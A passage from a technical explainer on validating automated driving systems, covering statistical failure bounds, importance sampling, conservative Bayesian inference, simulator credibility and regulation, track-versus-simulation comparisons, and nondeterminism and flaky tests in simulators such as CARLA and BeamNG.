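| Observed failure rate per scenario | 0 | 5% |
| 95% upper bound per scenario | 0.01% | about 10% |
| 95% upper bound on failures in service | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 10,000 hours |

The vehicle passed every class A test, but the upper bound on failures in service is ten times higher for class A than for class B. The vehicle meets class A scenarios so often that even a tiny failure rate would matter. Reducing A's bound to B's level would take about 300,000 passes.

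This doesn't mean that A is more dangerous. The vehicle failed in B during testing, whereas its true failure rate in A might be zero. The developer should fix B and test A further, because fixing B alone would lower the combined upper bound only from about 1.1 to 1.0 failures per 1,000 hours.

Severity could reverse the order of scenarios A and B. If failures in A scratch a bumper and failures in B kill a pedestrian, B probably deserves more attention. The exposures are also estimates, and an error in one changes that scenario's calculated risk by the same proportion. The sum leaves out any scenario missing from the catalogue, however dangerous it is.

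### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester run dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in traffic and q(x) its probability in the tests. If c(x) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, then

P(crash) = Σ p(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × c(x).

The tester can therefore draw n cases from q and estimate the crash probability as

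(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ), with weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 has a gap below 10 metres, but the tester uses gaps this short in half of 10,000 tests. Each short-gap test then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 200 short-gap tests end in a crash and no other tests do, the estimate is 200 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 4 crashes per 100,000 cut-ins. Ordinary sampling would have included only about ten short gaps and probably no crashes.

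The estimate is unbiased as long as q gives some chance to every case in which a crash can happen, but it can still be unreliable. The long-gap tests in the example have a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would raise the estimate from 4 to 24 per 100,000. A tester who is wrong about where the failures are can therefore get a low estimate for a long time before a crash raises it sharply.

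### Traffic trained to test the car

The weight for a whole journey is the product of p/q over every moment and every vehicle whose behaviour the tester has changed. With many changes, the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes useless. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues, addresses this problem. The study made the cover of *Nature* in March 2023, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) by CCAT, a research centre that helped to fund the work.

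Feng and colleagues surrounded the vehicle under test with simulated traffic based on recorded driving. Most vehicles behaved normally throughout. At selected moments, a neural network set the probability that the most threatening vehicle would do something dangerous, such as cutting in. They trained the network to make the crash-rate estimate more precise rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

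Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because almost nothing happens in most of the training data. Feng and colleagues deleted the uneventful moments and joined up the rest, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. In a simpler trial, where the only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

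On a simulated two-lane motorway, the vehicle crashed in about 1 in 300 tests of 400 metres with the trained traffic and about 1 in 6 million with normal traffic. After weighting, tests with the two kinds of traffic gave consistent estimates of the crash rate. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 tests with the trained traffic to estimate that rate to within 30%, and about 2,100 times as many, 190 million, with normal traffic. They also ran 234 million tests in normal traffic as a check, so the result is well supported for the simulated driver they used.

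The speed-up claimed in the abstract is 1,000 to 100,000 times. The simulated motorway experiments gave speed-ups of about 940 to 2,300 times, and the highest figures come from test tracks, where a real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The estimates reached the 30% target after 156 tests on one track and 117 on another, while testing in normal traffic would have needed more than 20 million on each. Nobody could run 20 million track tests, so this comparison could not be checked as the simulation results were.

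Reaching the target precision doesn't guarantee an accurate crash rate, because testers calculate both from the same weighted crashes. If they haven't yet seen a rare crash with a large weight, both the crash rate and its uncertainty will look too small. Feng and colleagues had a related problem during development, when one way of training the network produced traffic that gave too low a crash rate. They could tell because they had the result from normal traffic, which a tester using the method to save time would not have. The study also varied only traffic and road layout, and left weather for later.

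Researchers have since used the approach to estimate crash rates in a simulated town. *TeraSim* (2025) reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware, about 2,000 times the human rate. In Part II, Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the *Nature* study, report 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Much of the difference between the ratios comes from the human rate used, 1.86 crashes per million miles in the first study and 3.00 in the second. It is unclear how independent the studies are, because both report 936 hours of computing, even though one reports about 6,000 test drives and the other about 3,500.

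Both studies gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding vehicles, so the estimates leave out mistakes in detecting them. Autoware passed every cut-in case in Part II but still crashed far more often than human drivers, so a pass in one scenario is weak evidence of low overall risk. Many of its problems arose in other situations, such as at roundabouts, where it took its right of way even when other cars clearly weren't going to stop.

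### Does finding more faults make the car safer?

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that scenario-based testing gives developers no good way to tell when to stop testing, how much risk remains when they do, whether the faults they fixed mattered, or how errors in the simulator affect the results. Testing every scenario on a list doesn't solve this, because coverage measures what the testers tried, not how often the vehicle will fail.

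Edward Adams studied faults in large IBM software systems and found that more than 60% were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. A search for unusual scenarios might find many such faults, but fixing them all could improve safety less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the more common faults first.

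To compare the methods, Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing. A vehicle has one fault, which makes it fail in a random scenario with probability q. If testers find the fault, they remove it completely and add no new ones. After t random tests, the expected probability of failure is

q(1 − q)ᵗ.

A catalogue-based tester divides traffic into classes and runs tᵢ tests in class i, each with probability dᵢ of revealing the fault. The expected probability of failure is then

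q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × …

Suppose q is 1 in 10,000 and each tester can run 1,000 tests. The catalogue has 100 classes with ten tests each, and the fault occurs in only one class. Within each class, the tester samples cases in proportion to how often they occur in traffic.

| | Fault in a class that makes up 0.1% of traffic | Fault in a class that makes up 20% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one test in that class reveals it | 10% | 0.05% |
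| Risk left after 1,000 random tests | 90% | 90% |
| Risk left after 1,000 catalogue tests | 35% | 99.5% |

The catalogue is much better when the fault is in a rare class, because it gives that class ten tests where random sampling would give it about one. It is worse when the fault is in a common class, which random sampling would test 200 times. The methods are about equal when the class makes up 1% of traffic, which is an equal share among 100 classes. This model is deliberately simple, but it shows that neither method is always better.

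A defender of scenario-based testing can reply that finding faults is a separate and legitimate aim. An engineer doesn't need to know how often a car gets stuck at a roundabout before fixing the fault. Liu and colleagues reported that fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. The 5,000-year argument also weakens as fleets grow. A fault that one car would meet every 5,000 years would appear twice a year in a fleet of 10,000, and it is worth finding if it can kill someone.

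Zhao and colleagues largely accept this distinction. They say that scenario-based testing is more naturally suited to debugging, and testing on random samples of traffic to deciding whether to accept a system. They also allow that a catalogue can support an estimate of risk if it includes how often scenarios occur, within and across classes. Their reply therefore justifies using scenarios to search for faults, but not treating the number found, or the absence of new ones, as evidence of a low failure rate. A developer who wants to find faults and also estimate risk should keep a separate random sample for the estimate and not debug with it.

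### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods can use evidence from before the tests, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000". The assessor then takes the least favourable result from all the prior distributions consistent with that statement.

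Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no worse than a target ε. The assessor wants to show that it is no worse than some less demanding bound b. In the worst case with no failures, a system that meets the target only just meets it, and one that misses it is only just worse than b. After n passes, the assessor can be confident in the bound to degree

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

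With a target of 1 in 10,000 and a bound of 1 in 1,000, the number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence is as follows.

| Prior confidence that the system meets the target | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 830 |
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 10% | about 5,710 |
| Classical bound, no prior | about 3,000 |

An assessor's prior confidence also changes how many test miles are needed to support a safety claim. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues examine a claim that requires 275 million miles without a death under the classical calculation. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. No number of miles without a death can support a claim that the vehicle is more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that.

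Much therefore depends on the evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using, for example, a simple, separately verified safety system that can stop the car. This is reasonable, but a developer who chooses 90% mainly to reduce the testing has gained nothing. Publishing the result for several values of θ would be sensible.

The least favourable prior for one quantity, such as confidence in a bound, may be too optimistic for another, such as the expected failure rate, so assessors who want conservative estimates have to repeat the calculation for each. Poor records cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that made four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. They show that if the log doesn't record the type of each error, even an assessor who tries to allow for this cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic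 conclusion.

### What a fix does to earlier evidence

Suppose the developer fixes the fault in class B and reruns the same 100 tests, and all of them pass. This shows that the fix works in the five cases that failed. It doesn't show that the failure rate is below 3%, as 100 passes normally would, because the developer already knew which cases to fix. To show that, the new software would have to pass 100 new cases drawn at random. The 30,000 passes in class A also came from testing the old software, so the developer should run those tests again.

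Where repeating the tests is too expensive, an assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to count earlier results in part. The assessor states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues start with an old version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim above. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no extra miles. At 99% it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million.

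The last figure is surprisingly high, given that the old version needed only 69 million miles from the start. It is higher because the assessor had a strong reason to trust the old version's design, but trusts the new one only through the comparison. If the same design argument still holds for the new version, the assessor should include it. If the fix has undermined that argument, the extra miles are needed to make up for the lost evidence.

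The same reasoning applies when the vehicle stays the same and the conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car tested in winter that will now drive in the same city in summer, when there are fewer dangerous situations. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that old evidence may count for much less than its volume implies, even when the new conditions look easier. The paper leaves software changes to future work.

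Retesting after each fix also makes a lucky pass more likely. A system that fails once in 1,000 tests has about a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 new tests by luck. If a developer tries 20 versions in turn, none of them any better, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The safety case should therefore record how many versions took the final test, including those that failed.

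## When can a simulated result be believed?

If a vehicle passes all of 3,000 random cut-in tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If the tests ran in a simulator, that bound applies to the simulated vehicle. If the simulator reproduces only half of the real vehicle's failures and shows a pass for the rest, the bound for the real vehicle is about 0.2%. If it reproduces one failure in ten, the bound is about 1%. The simulator has to be compared with real vehicles to find the missing failures, because it will keep showing passes for them however many tests are run.

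### Five places where errors get in

A driving simulator is a chain of models, which engineers call a toolchain, and each part can be wrong in its own way.

| Part | How engineers can measure the error | Results it distorts most |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Give the real and simulated car the same commands and compare speed, path and stopping distance | Emergency braking and swerving, especially on wet or sloping roads |
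| Sensors | Put the real sensor and its model in front of the same object and compare the data, then what the software detects | Pedestrians at night, glare, rain, partly hidden objects |
| Other road users | Compare simulated gaps, speeds and reactions with recordings that nobody used to build the model | Merging, roundabouts, hesitant pedestrians |
| Scene | Survey the site and compare road shape, sight lines, grip and lighting | Cases where a slope or hedge limits what the car can see |
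| Link to the driving software | Time-stamp messages in the vehicle and the simulator and compare the delays | Any test that the vehicle passes narrowly |

A simulation error is more likely to change a test's verdict when the result is close to the limit. In the cut-in described earlier, the automated vehicle closes on the other car at 25 km/h, reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². From a 12-metre gap, the simulated car avoids a collision with 1.04 metres to spare. If the real car can brake at only 4.5 m/s² on that road, the cars collide. They also collide if the simulated braking is accurate but the real software responds 0.2 seconds later than in the simulator. From a 50-metre gap, neither error changes the verdict. A simulator can therefore give correct verdicts for most of a catalogue but wrong ones for the narrow passes and failures that adversarial searches look for.

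Errors in simulated sensor data are hard to measure. To simulate lidar, which measures distance with laser light, software can trace each beam to the first surface it meets and calculate how much light returns. Spray, wet tarmac and dark clothing make that calculation difficult. A simulated camera image can look convincing to a person but lead the driving software to detect different things than it would in a real image. Engineers therefore need to run the software on real and simulated data from the same scene and compare what it detects, at what distance and for how long.

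A simulator needs to reproduce how perception errors cluster in time, as well as their average rate. Suppose the real software misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, at ten images per second. If the simulator draws each miss independently, the probability of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. On a real road, low sun can cause ten misses in a row, so the same 10% average may include whole seconds in which the car doesn't detect the pedestrian. The simulator would almost never test what happens after such a gap. Tests that skip sensor models, like the Autoware crash-rate studies, can't reveal perception failures at all.

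Simulated road users can cause false failures as well as false passes. If a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested vehicle does. If the tested vehicle brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, a car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simulated drivers that react can fix this, but if they give way more readily than real drivers, a vehicle that forces its way into every gap will look safe.

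A simulator can hide delays in the driving software by pausing its world until the software finishes a calculation. In the vehicle, the software runs on different hardware, and traffic keeps moving while it calculates. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the vehicle's actual computer to the simulator. This can reveal timing and interface faults, according to *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026).

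Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the real car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², while the simulated car reacts in 0.62 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². Both stop in about 20.7 metres from 50 km/h, so a test at that speed would seem to validate the simulator. From 100 km/h, the real car needs about 3.5 metres more than the simulated one. Checking reaction time and braking separately would expose both errors.

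### Validation for a stated use

Singh and colleagues argue that a simulator's fidelity should be judged separately for each claim, by whether the simulator represents the dynamics on which that claim depends. A simulator with crude graphics may be good enough for testing brakes, while even a photorealistic one is useless for testing winter driving if its simulated tyres never lose grip.

To validate a simulator for motorway cut-ins, a developer could take these steps:

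1. State the use, for example judging whether two cars touch on a dry, straight motorway at 80–130 km/h.
2. Choose concrete scenarios that include the ends of that range and cases close to the pass-or-fail boundary, and decide how accurate the simulator has to be.
3. Run each scenario several times on a track and record what both cars actually did, because no driver will reproduce a 12-metre gap exactly.
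4. Put the recorded starting conditions and the other car's movements back into the simulator and run it again. Otherwise the comparison mixes errors in the simulator with errors on the track.
5. Compare the vehicles' paths over time, and then the verdicts.

The dummy targets and positioning equipment on the track need validating too, as Op den Camp and de Gelder point out.

The comparison can then set a safety margin. Suppose 20 pairs of runs show that the simulator overestimates the closest distance by 0.3 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of them are below

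0.3 + 2.4 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 metres,

where 2.4 is the statistical factor for 20 measurements. A simulated pass by less than 1.3 metres then shouldn't count as a pass. The 12-metre cut-in, with 1.04 metres to spare, has to go to the track. With a very large number of pairs the factor would approach 1.64 and the margin 0.96 metres, so the same simulated result would count.

Pass/fail verdicts from simulation and the track need a separate comparison, because a false failure wastes an engineer's time, while a false pass ends up as evidence in the safety case. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of simulated passes are false, a developer must repeat about 59 randomly chosen passes on the track, and all must pass. The result holds only for the conditions in the sample. If every track test took place on a dry road, the tests give no evidence that the 1.3-metre margin holds in rain.

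### What the UN, the EU and NASA ask for

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require credible test environments and a safety case, so an assessor has to judge whether the simulator is good enough for each claim. A proposal of 10 June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. This is consistent with validating a simulator for a stated use, and would give an assessor grounds to reject a wet-road result from a simulator validated only on dry roads.

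The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles covers uncertainty in more detail. It requires manufacturers to address the following sources of uncertainty. The table adds examples from the cut-in.

| Source of uncertainty | What the manufacturer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Estimate critical inputs robustly, for instance by repeated measurement | Measure the road's grip several times |
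| Model parameters | Give a distribution or confidence interval where it can't fix a single value | State a range for the brakes' delay |
| Model structure | Put a number on the effect of modelling assumptions, where possible by comparing different models | Run the test with two tyre models |

The manufacturer also has to try to separate uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce from variation that will always remain. Better measurements can narrow the range for the brakes' delay, but drivers will still change lanes in different ways. None of these provisions limits the size of the uncertainty. A manufacturer could meet them with a simulator that is too inaccurate for a given test, as long as the documents make this clear and the assessor notices.

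The documents go into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer must deliver with the matching simulator release and maintain for as long as it uses the simulator. The approval authority may audit the handbook or run physical tests. The guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues has separate chapters on verification, which checks that the software does what its designers intended, and validation, which compares it with the real world. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU regulation in March 2026 but left the simulation requirements unchanged.

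In May 2026, a workshop discussed how to use virtual testing more widely in vehicle regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills among the points that still needed agreement. Until the required safety margin is agreed, it is unclear whether the cut-in with 1.04 metres to spare is a pass.

Authorities may also run their own confirmatory tests in simulation if the tests stay within the toolchain's scope and capability, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a proposed explanation of the UN regulation. An authority that runs such a test in the manufacturer's simulator can catch a misreported result, but the test will repeat any error in the simulator.

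Spaceflight engineers have dealt with similar problems for longer. NASA issued an interim standard for models and simulations in 2006, and the latest version is NASA-STD-7009B, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). It applies to models of any kind, not just of vehicles. The project that uses a model defines the acceptance criteria, and a technical authority must approve them. This stops a team from deciding by itself, after seeing the results, that its simulator was accurate enough.

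According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, published by the vendor Validas, the standard has 43 requirements, which projects can adapt to the risk that a simulation's results carry. It rates credibility from level 0, for insufficient evidence, to level 4. For validation, level 4 means that all the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system over its full range of operation. A simulator for city driving could hardly reach that level, because the full range includes crashes that testers would not want to stage. A lower rating would still be useful if it made the missing evidence clear to whoever approves the vehicle.

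NASA rates several aspects of credibility. Singh and colleagues propose combining the ratings with a weakest-link rule, under which strong evidence on one aspect can't make up for weak evidence on another. This seems right for a safety claim, because excellent tyre models don't help if the simulated camera detects pedestrians that the real one misses.

### Twenty-three runs with a pedestrian dummy

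Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same tests in simulation and on a track in California. They used a Lincoln car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and built a detailed virtual copy of the track from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

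About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests to repeat on a track with a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and similar to other safe tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

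The simulation and track verdicts agreed in 19 of 23 runs. If the runs were independent, a difference this large in track results between the simulated failures and the simulated passes would arise by chance about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that simulation can pick out tests worth running on a track. One of the five unsafe runs ended with the car hitting the dummy.

The evidence for trusting simulated passes is much weaker. A developer needs to know what share of real failures the simulator catches. In these runs, one in 15 simulated passes was unsafe on the track. If that rate held for all the simulated passes, the simulator would have missed about 85 real failures among the 1,294 tests and caught only about 16, or one in six. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the one unsafe run came from a test chosen for being close to the boundary. But five safe runs of the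 safest tests are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so the experiment can't rule the estimate out.

The simulation and track tests agreed less well on distances than on verdicts. In one test, the closest distance was 4.8 metres in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres on the track. In another, the simulated car stayed at least 5.9 metres away, but one track run was a near-collision at 1.9 metres. Some of the difference came from the track equipment. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone had to trigger it by hand when a countdown ended.

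To separate the causes, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. They measured the average difference between paths on a scale that counts a metre and a second equally. It was 0.9 to 1.4 between track and simulation, and 0.2 to 0.4 between repeated simulations. At the worst point, track and simulation differed by 5 to 11. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope accurately. Other possible causes were sparser lidar data in the simulator and Apollo running on different hardware. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

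The researchers also replayed the track data to find out what caused the six unsafe runs. In four, Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Before the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, which would almost never happen if misses were random and independent. If a simulated failure had a different cause from the one on the track, the two results would agree only by luck, and engineers who fixed the simulated failure might leave the real fault in place.

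The experiment covered one scenario and used a version of Apollo from January 2019, so its percentages are weak evidence about current simulators. Such comparisons are rare because they take so much labour. In this one, about eight people spent half a day setting up and another half-day doing around 25 runs. Six years later, Singh and colleagues write that direct comparisons with reality can reduce a simulator's error, but that the developer still has to say which dynamics the simulator represents and which it leaves out.

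In *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, a 2020 dissertation funded by BMW, Wagner checked a case against a real drive before varying it, the same approach as in the PEGASUS poster mentioned earlier. He reproduced a recorded drive in simulation, compared the two, and then generated 500 variations of the drive.

### Scenes from recordings and learned worlds

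Developers can now build a simulated scene from a recorded drive. Software fits a three-dimensional model to the camera images and lidar data, then renders what the sensors would have recorded from a slightly different position. The road, buildings and light come from a real place, which avoids many of the errors people make when they model a street by hand.

The usual check on a reconstructed scene is to leave out some of the recorded images and see whether the reconstruction can reproduce them. But those images come from the same drive and path as the rest, so the check doesn't cover the unrecorded views that the tested vehicle would need if it swerved two metres to the left. A better test would be to send a second car along that new path, run the driving software on both its real images and the reconstructed ones, and compare the detections. This is practical if the scene contains a parked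 van, but not if it involves a child running into the road.

A reconstruction also reproduces only the behaviour that was recorded. It can show accurately what a cyclist looked like, but not what the cyclist would have done if the car had braked a second earlier. The developer still needs a model of the cyclist's behaviour to predict that, and the realistic image makes the model's errors easier to miss.

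Learned world models replace more of the simulator. A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded driving to predict what the sensors will detect next, given what they have detected so far and what the car does. The developer can start from a real scene and let the driving software steer and brake while the network generates each new image, so nobody has to write separate rules for traffic, light or rain.

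Errors are harder to locate in a world model, where a neural network generates the images. If a pedestrian disappears, a passing van might have hidden them or the network might have made a mistake. A conventional simulator stores every object's position, so it can calculate exactly how close the car came to each one. A world model that produces only video has no record of positions, so the tester has to estimate distances from the images with other software, which adds its own errors. The tester also has to check the car's response, because a network may have learned that brake lights usually come before slowing down without having learned how far a car travels on ice.

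Rare events are the biggest difficulty. Recordings contain many more near misses than crashes, so a network trained on them could learn that dangerous situations usually end well. If it then made simulated drivers swerve out of the way more often than real drivers do, the tested vehicle would look safer than it is. Developers could correct this by training on more crashes, but they would still need data from separate crashes to check the result.

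Collecting enough examples of a rare event takes a discouraging amount of driving. If a wheel comes off a vehicle ahead once in 10 million miles, a fleet would have to record about 590 million miles to find the 59 examples needed, as calculated above, to show that fewer than 5% of passes are false. That is more than twice the distance in the RAND calculation for fatal crashes, and avoiding that mileage was the reason for using simulation. Realistic images don't reduce the number of miles needed. World models may still be very useful for suggesting scenarios that engineers can check by other means.

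### When nobody can run the physical test

The same circularity affects every kind of simulator. Developers need simulation most for events that are too dangerous or too rare to test physically, but they have the least data to validate it for those events. Some methods reduce this problem, but none removes it.

Component tests split a dangerous event into parts that engineers can test safely. They can measure braking on an empty wet track, detection with a stationary dummy at night, and computing delays in a laboratory, all without driving at a child. But some failures arise only when the parts interact. Apollo's switching between giving way and going first depended on how the pedestrian's movement, the prediction and the car's movement affected one another. No separate brake or sensor test would have produced it.

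Staged fidelity means moving selected tests to increasingly realistic equipment. A developer might run 100,000 cut-ins with simple sensor models, repeat 1,000 of the closest ones with the vehicle's actual computer, and take 20 to the track with soft targets. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) proposes a method for deciding which equipment each test needs. If the developer moves on only the tests that look dangerous, tests that the simple simulator wrongly shows as safe never reach the next stage. The developer should therefore also take to the track a random sample of the tests that passed comfortably.

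Finally, the developer can calculate how the measured uncertainty of each component affects the result. Suppose that, for the 12-metre cut-in, the real car might respond 0.1 seconds later than the simulated one, brake 10% less hard and have a position error of 0.3 metres. These errors would reduce the car's margin by about 0.7, 0.45 and 0.3 metres. If all three happen together, the car loses about 1.4 metres, more than the 1.04 metres it had to spare. If they are independent, the developer would usually combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 0.9 metres, so the car passes.

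The assumption that the errors are independent is hard to justify, because heavy rain can delay detection and weaken braking at the same time. Unless the developer has evidence that the errors don't occur together, they should mark the result "undecided" in the test matrix.

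## Can someone else get the same result?

Suppose a developer reports that its vehicle avoided a collision in 2,990 of 3,000 simulated cut-ins. An outsider could recalculate the verdicts from the developer's logs, run the same tests again, rebuild them in another simulator, or test the claim with new scenarios. People call all four "reproducing" the result, but each detects different mistakes.

| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can detect | What it would miss |
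|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analyse the logs | Raw traces and the pass criterion | Scoring errors and miscounted runs | Runs the developer left out |
| Rerun the same package | Driving software, simulator, scenario files and settings | Missing settings, altered logs, and verdicts that change from run to run | Errors built into the package |
| Rebuild the tests in another simulator | Driving software and a full description of the scenarios | Results that depend on one simulator's physics or sensor models | Errors that both simulators share |
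| Test the claim with new scenarios | The claim, the operational design domain (ODD) and access to the driving software | Tuning to the known tests, or a narrow choice of scenarios | Errors in the simulator, if it is the same one |

Engineers call a result repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same setup, and reproducible if it also holds for a different team or setup. A result can be both even if the simulator doesn't match the real car.

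*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) reports faults that show why the checks differ. In one scenario in the simulator CARLA, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier in all ten runs, but the number of collisions CARLA recorded ranged from zero to five. Someone with only the scores would think the car had behaved differently from run to run, but the position traces show that it hadn't.

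The other fault was in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, which did not reset properly between consecutive scenarios. Rerunning the scenarios in a different order could expose this kind of fault, but re-analysing the logs probably wouldn't, because the traces would look normal.

### Why identical settings give different outcomes

Some randomness is deliberate. A simulated pedestrian may wait or cross at random, and testers can repeat the result by reusing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Unintended randomness is harder to control. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews its sources in simulators built on video-game software, such as CARLA.

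One source of differences between runs is the order of calculations. A simulator splits its work into threads that run at the same time, and the operating system decides which goes first. The order matters because computers round numbers. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding is repeatable if the order stays the same, so the differences come from the changing order. Graphics processors add to the problem because they spread calculations over many cores.

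Results can also differ because a simulator moves the world forward in small time steps, and game software often lets the length of those steps vary with how busy the computer is. In the cut-in described earlier, the automated vehicle closes on the other car at 25 km/h. A simple physics engine that uses the speed at the start of each step overestimates the distance closed during braking by about 17 cm with 0.05-second steps and about 35 cm with 0.1-second steps. The closest distance between the two cars therefore changes if the step length changes between runs.

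Network delay can change the result when the driving software and the simulator run on separate computers. If a braking command arrives 50 milliseconds late and the simulator doesn't wait for it, two cars closing at 7 m/s come another 35 cm closer. The CARLA simulator has a synchronous mode that makes it wait. A single bit in the computer's memory also flips occasionally, which becomes more likely over thousands of hours of testing unless the memory corrects its own errors.

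Finally, the software under test may itself be random. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of a lift controller that uses a genetic algorithm to decide which lift answers which call. The simulator is deterministic, but the system behaves differently from run to run. This is especially troublesome in delta debugging, where software removes parts of a failing test one at a time to find the smallest version that still fails. If the test passes after a part is removed, that part may have been needed to cause the failure, or the test may have passed by chance.

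### How far the paths drift

Chance and colleagues measured how much the simulator itself contributes to variation between runs by leaving out driving software. They gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes at a T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6 and ran each of six tests 1,000 times at several levels of computer load, using a fixed physics time step and synchronous mode. They then calculated the largest standard deviation across runs in the position of any car or pedestrian at any moment.

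With only pedestrians, the spread in position between runs was less than a billionth of a millimetre. It reached 3 cm with two cars that didn't touch, and 59 cm when a car hit a pedestrian. In that last test, the position of a second car not involved in the collision also began to vary between runs about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues had set 1 cm as the acceptable limit. CARLA stayed within it only when they ignored everything after a collision and kept processor load at 75% or less.

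They also found that the drift can be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, someone who made only 100 runs would have had a 26% chance of seeing a deviation that large, and would probably have called the simulator deterministic.

Although a few centimetres would hardly matter in a cut-in that the vehicle passes with a metre to spare, they can change what driving software decides to do, and the decisions can then diverge completely. Osikowicz and colleagues describe a test in which a car meets another at a four-way junction. In different runs, the car got through safely, hit the other car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then forced its way through with several collisions.

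### How often the verdict changes

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed anything. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati looked for flaky tests in CARLA and another simulator, BeamNG. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four setups and 100 for a slow fifth setup, then ran every test ten times. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed at least once.

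| Setup | Stays in lane | Keeps clear of vehicles | Keeps clear of pavement and fixed objects | Reaches destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (100 tests) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

Pylot and Transfuser are research driving systems. Pylot uses separate neural networks within a conventional design, while Transfuser uses a single network to produce the driving commands. The tests in the two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and driver, so the range from 1% to 67% for staying in lane comes largely from what the tests contain. A flakiness rate for "BeamNG" or "CARLA" therefore means little without a description of the tests.

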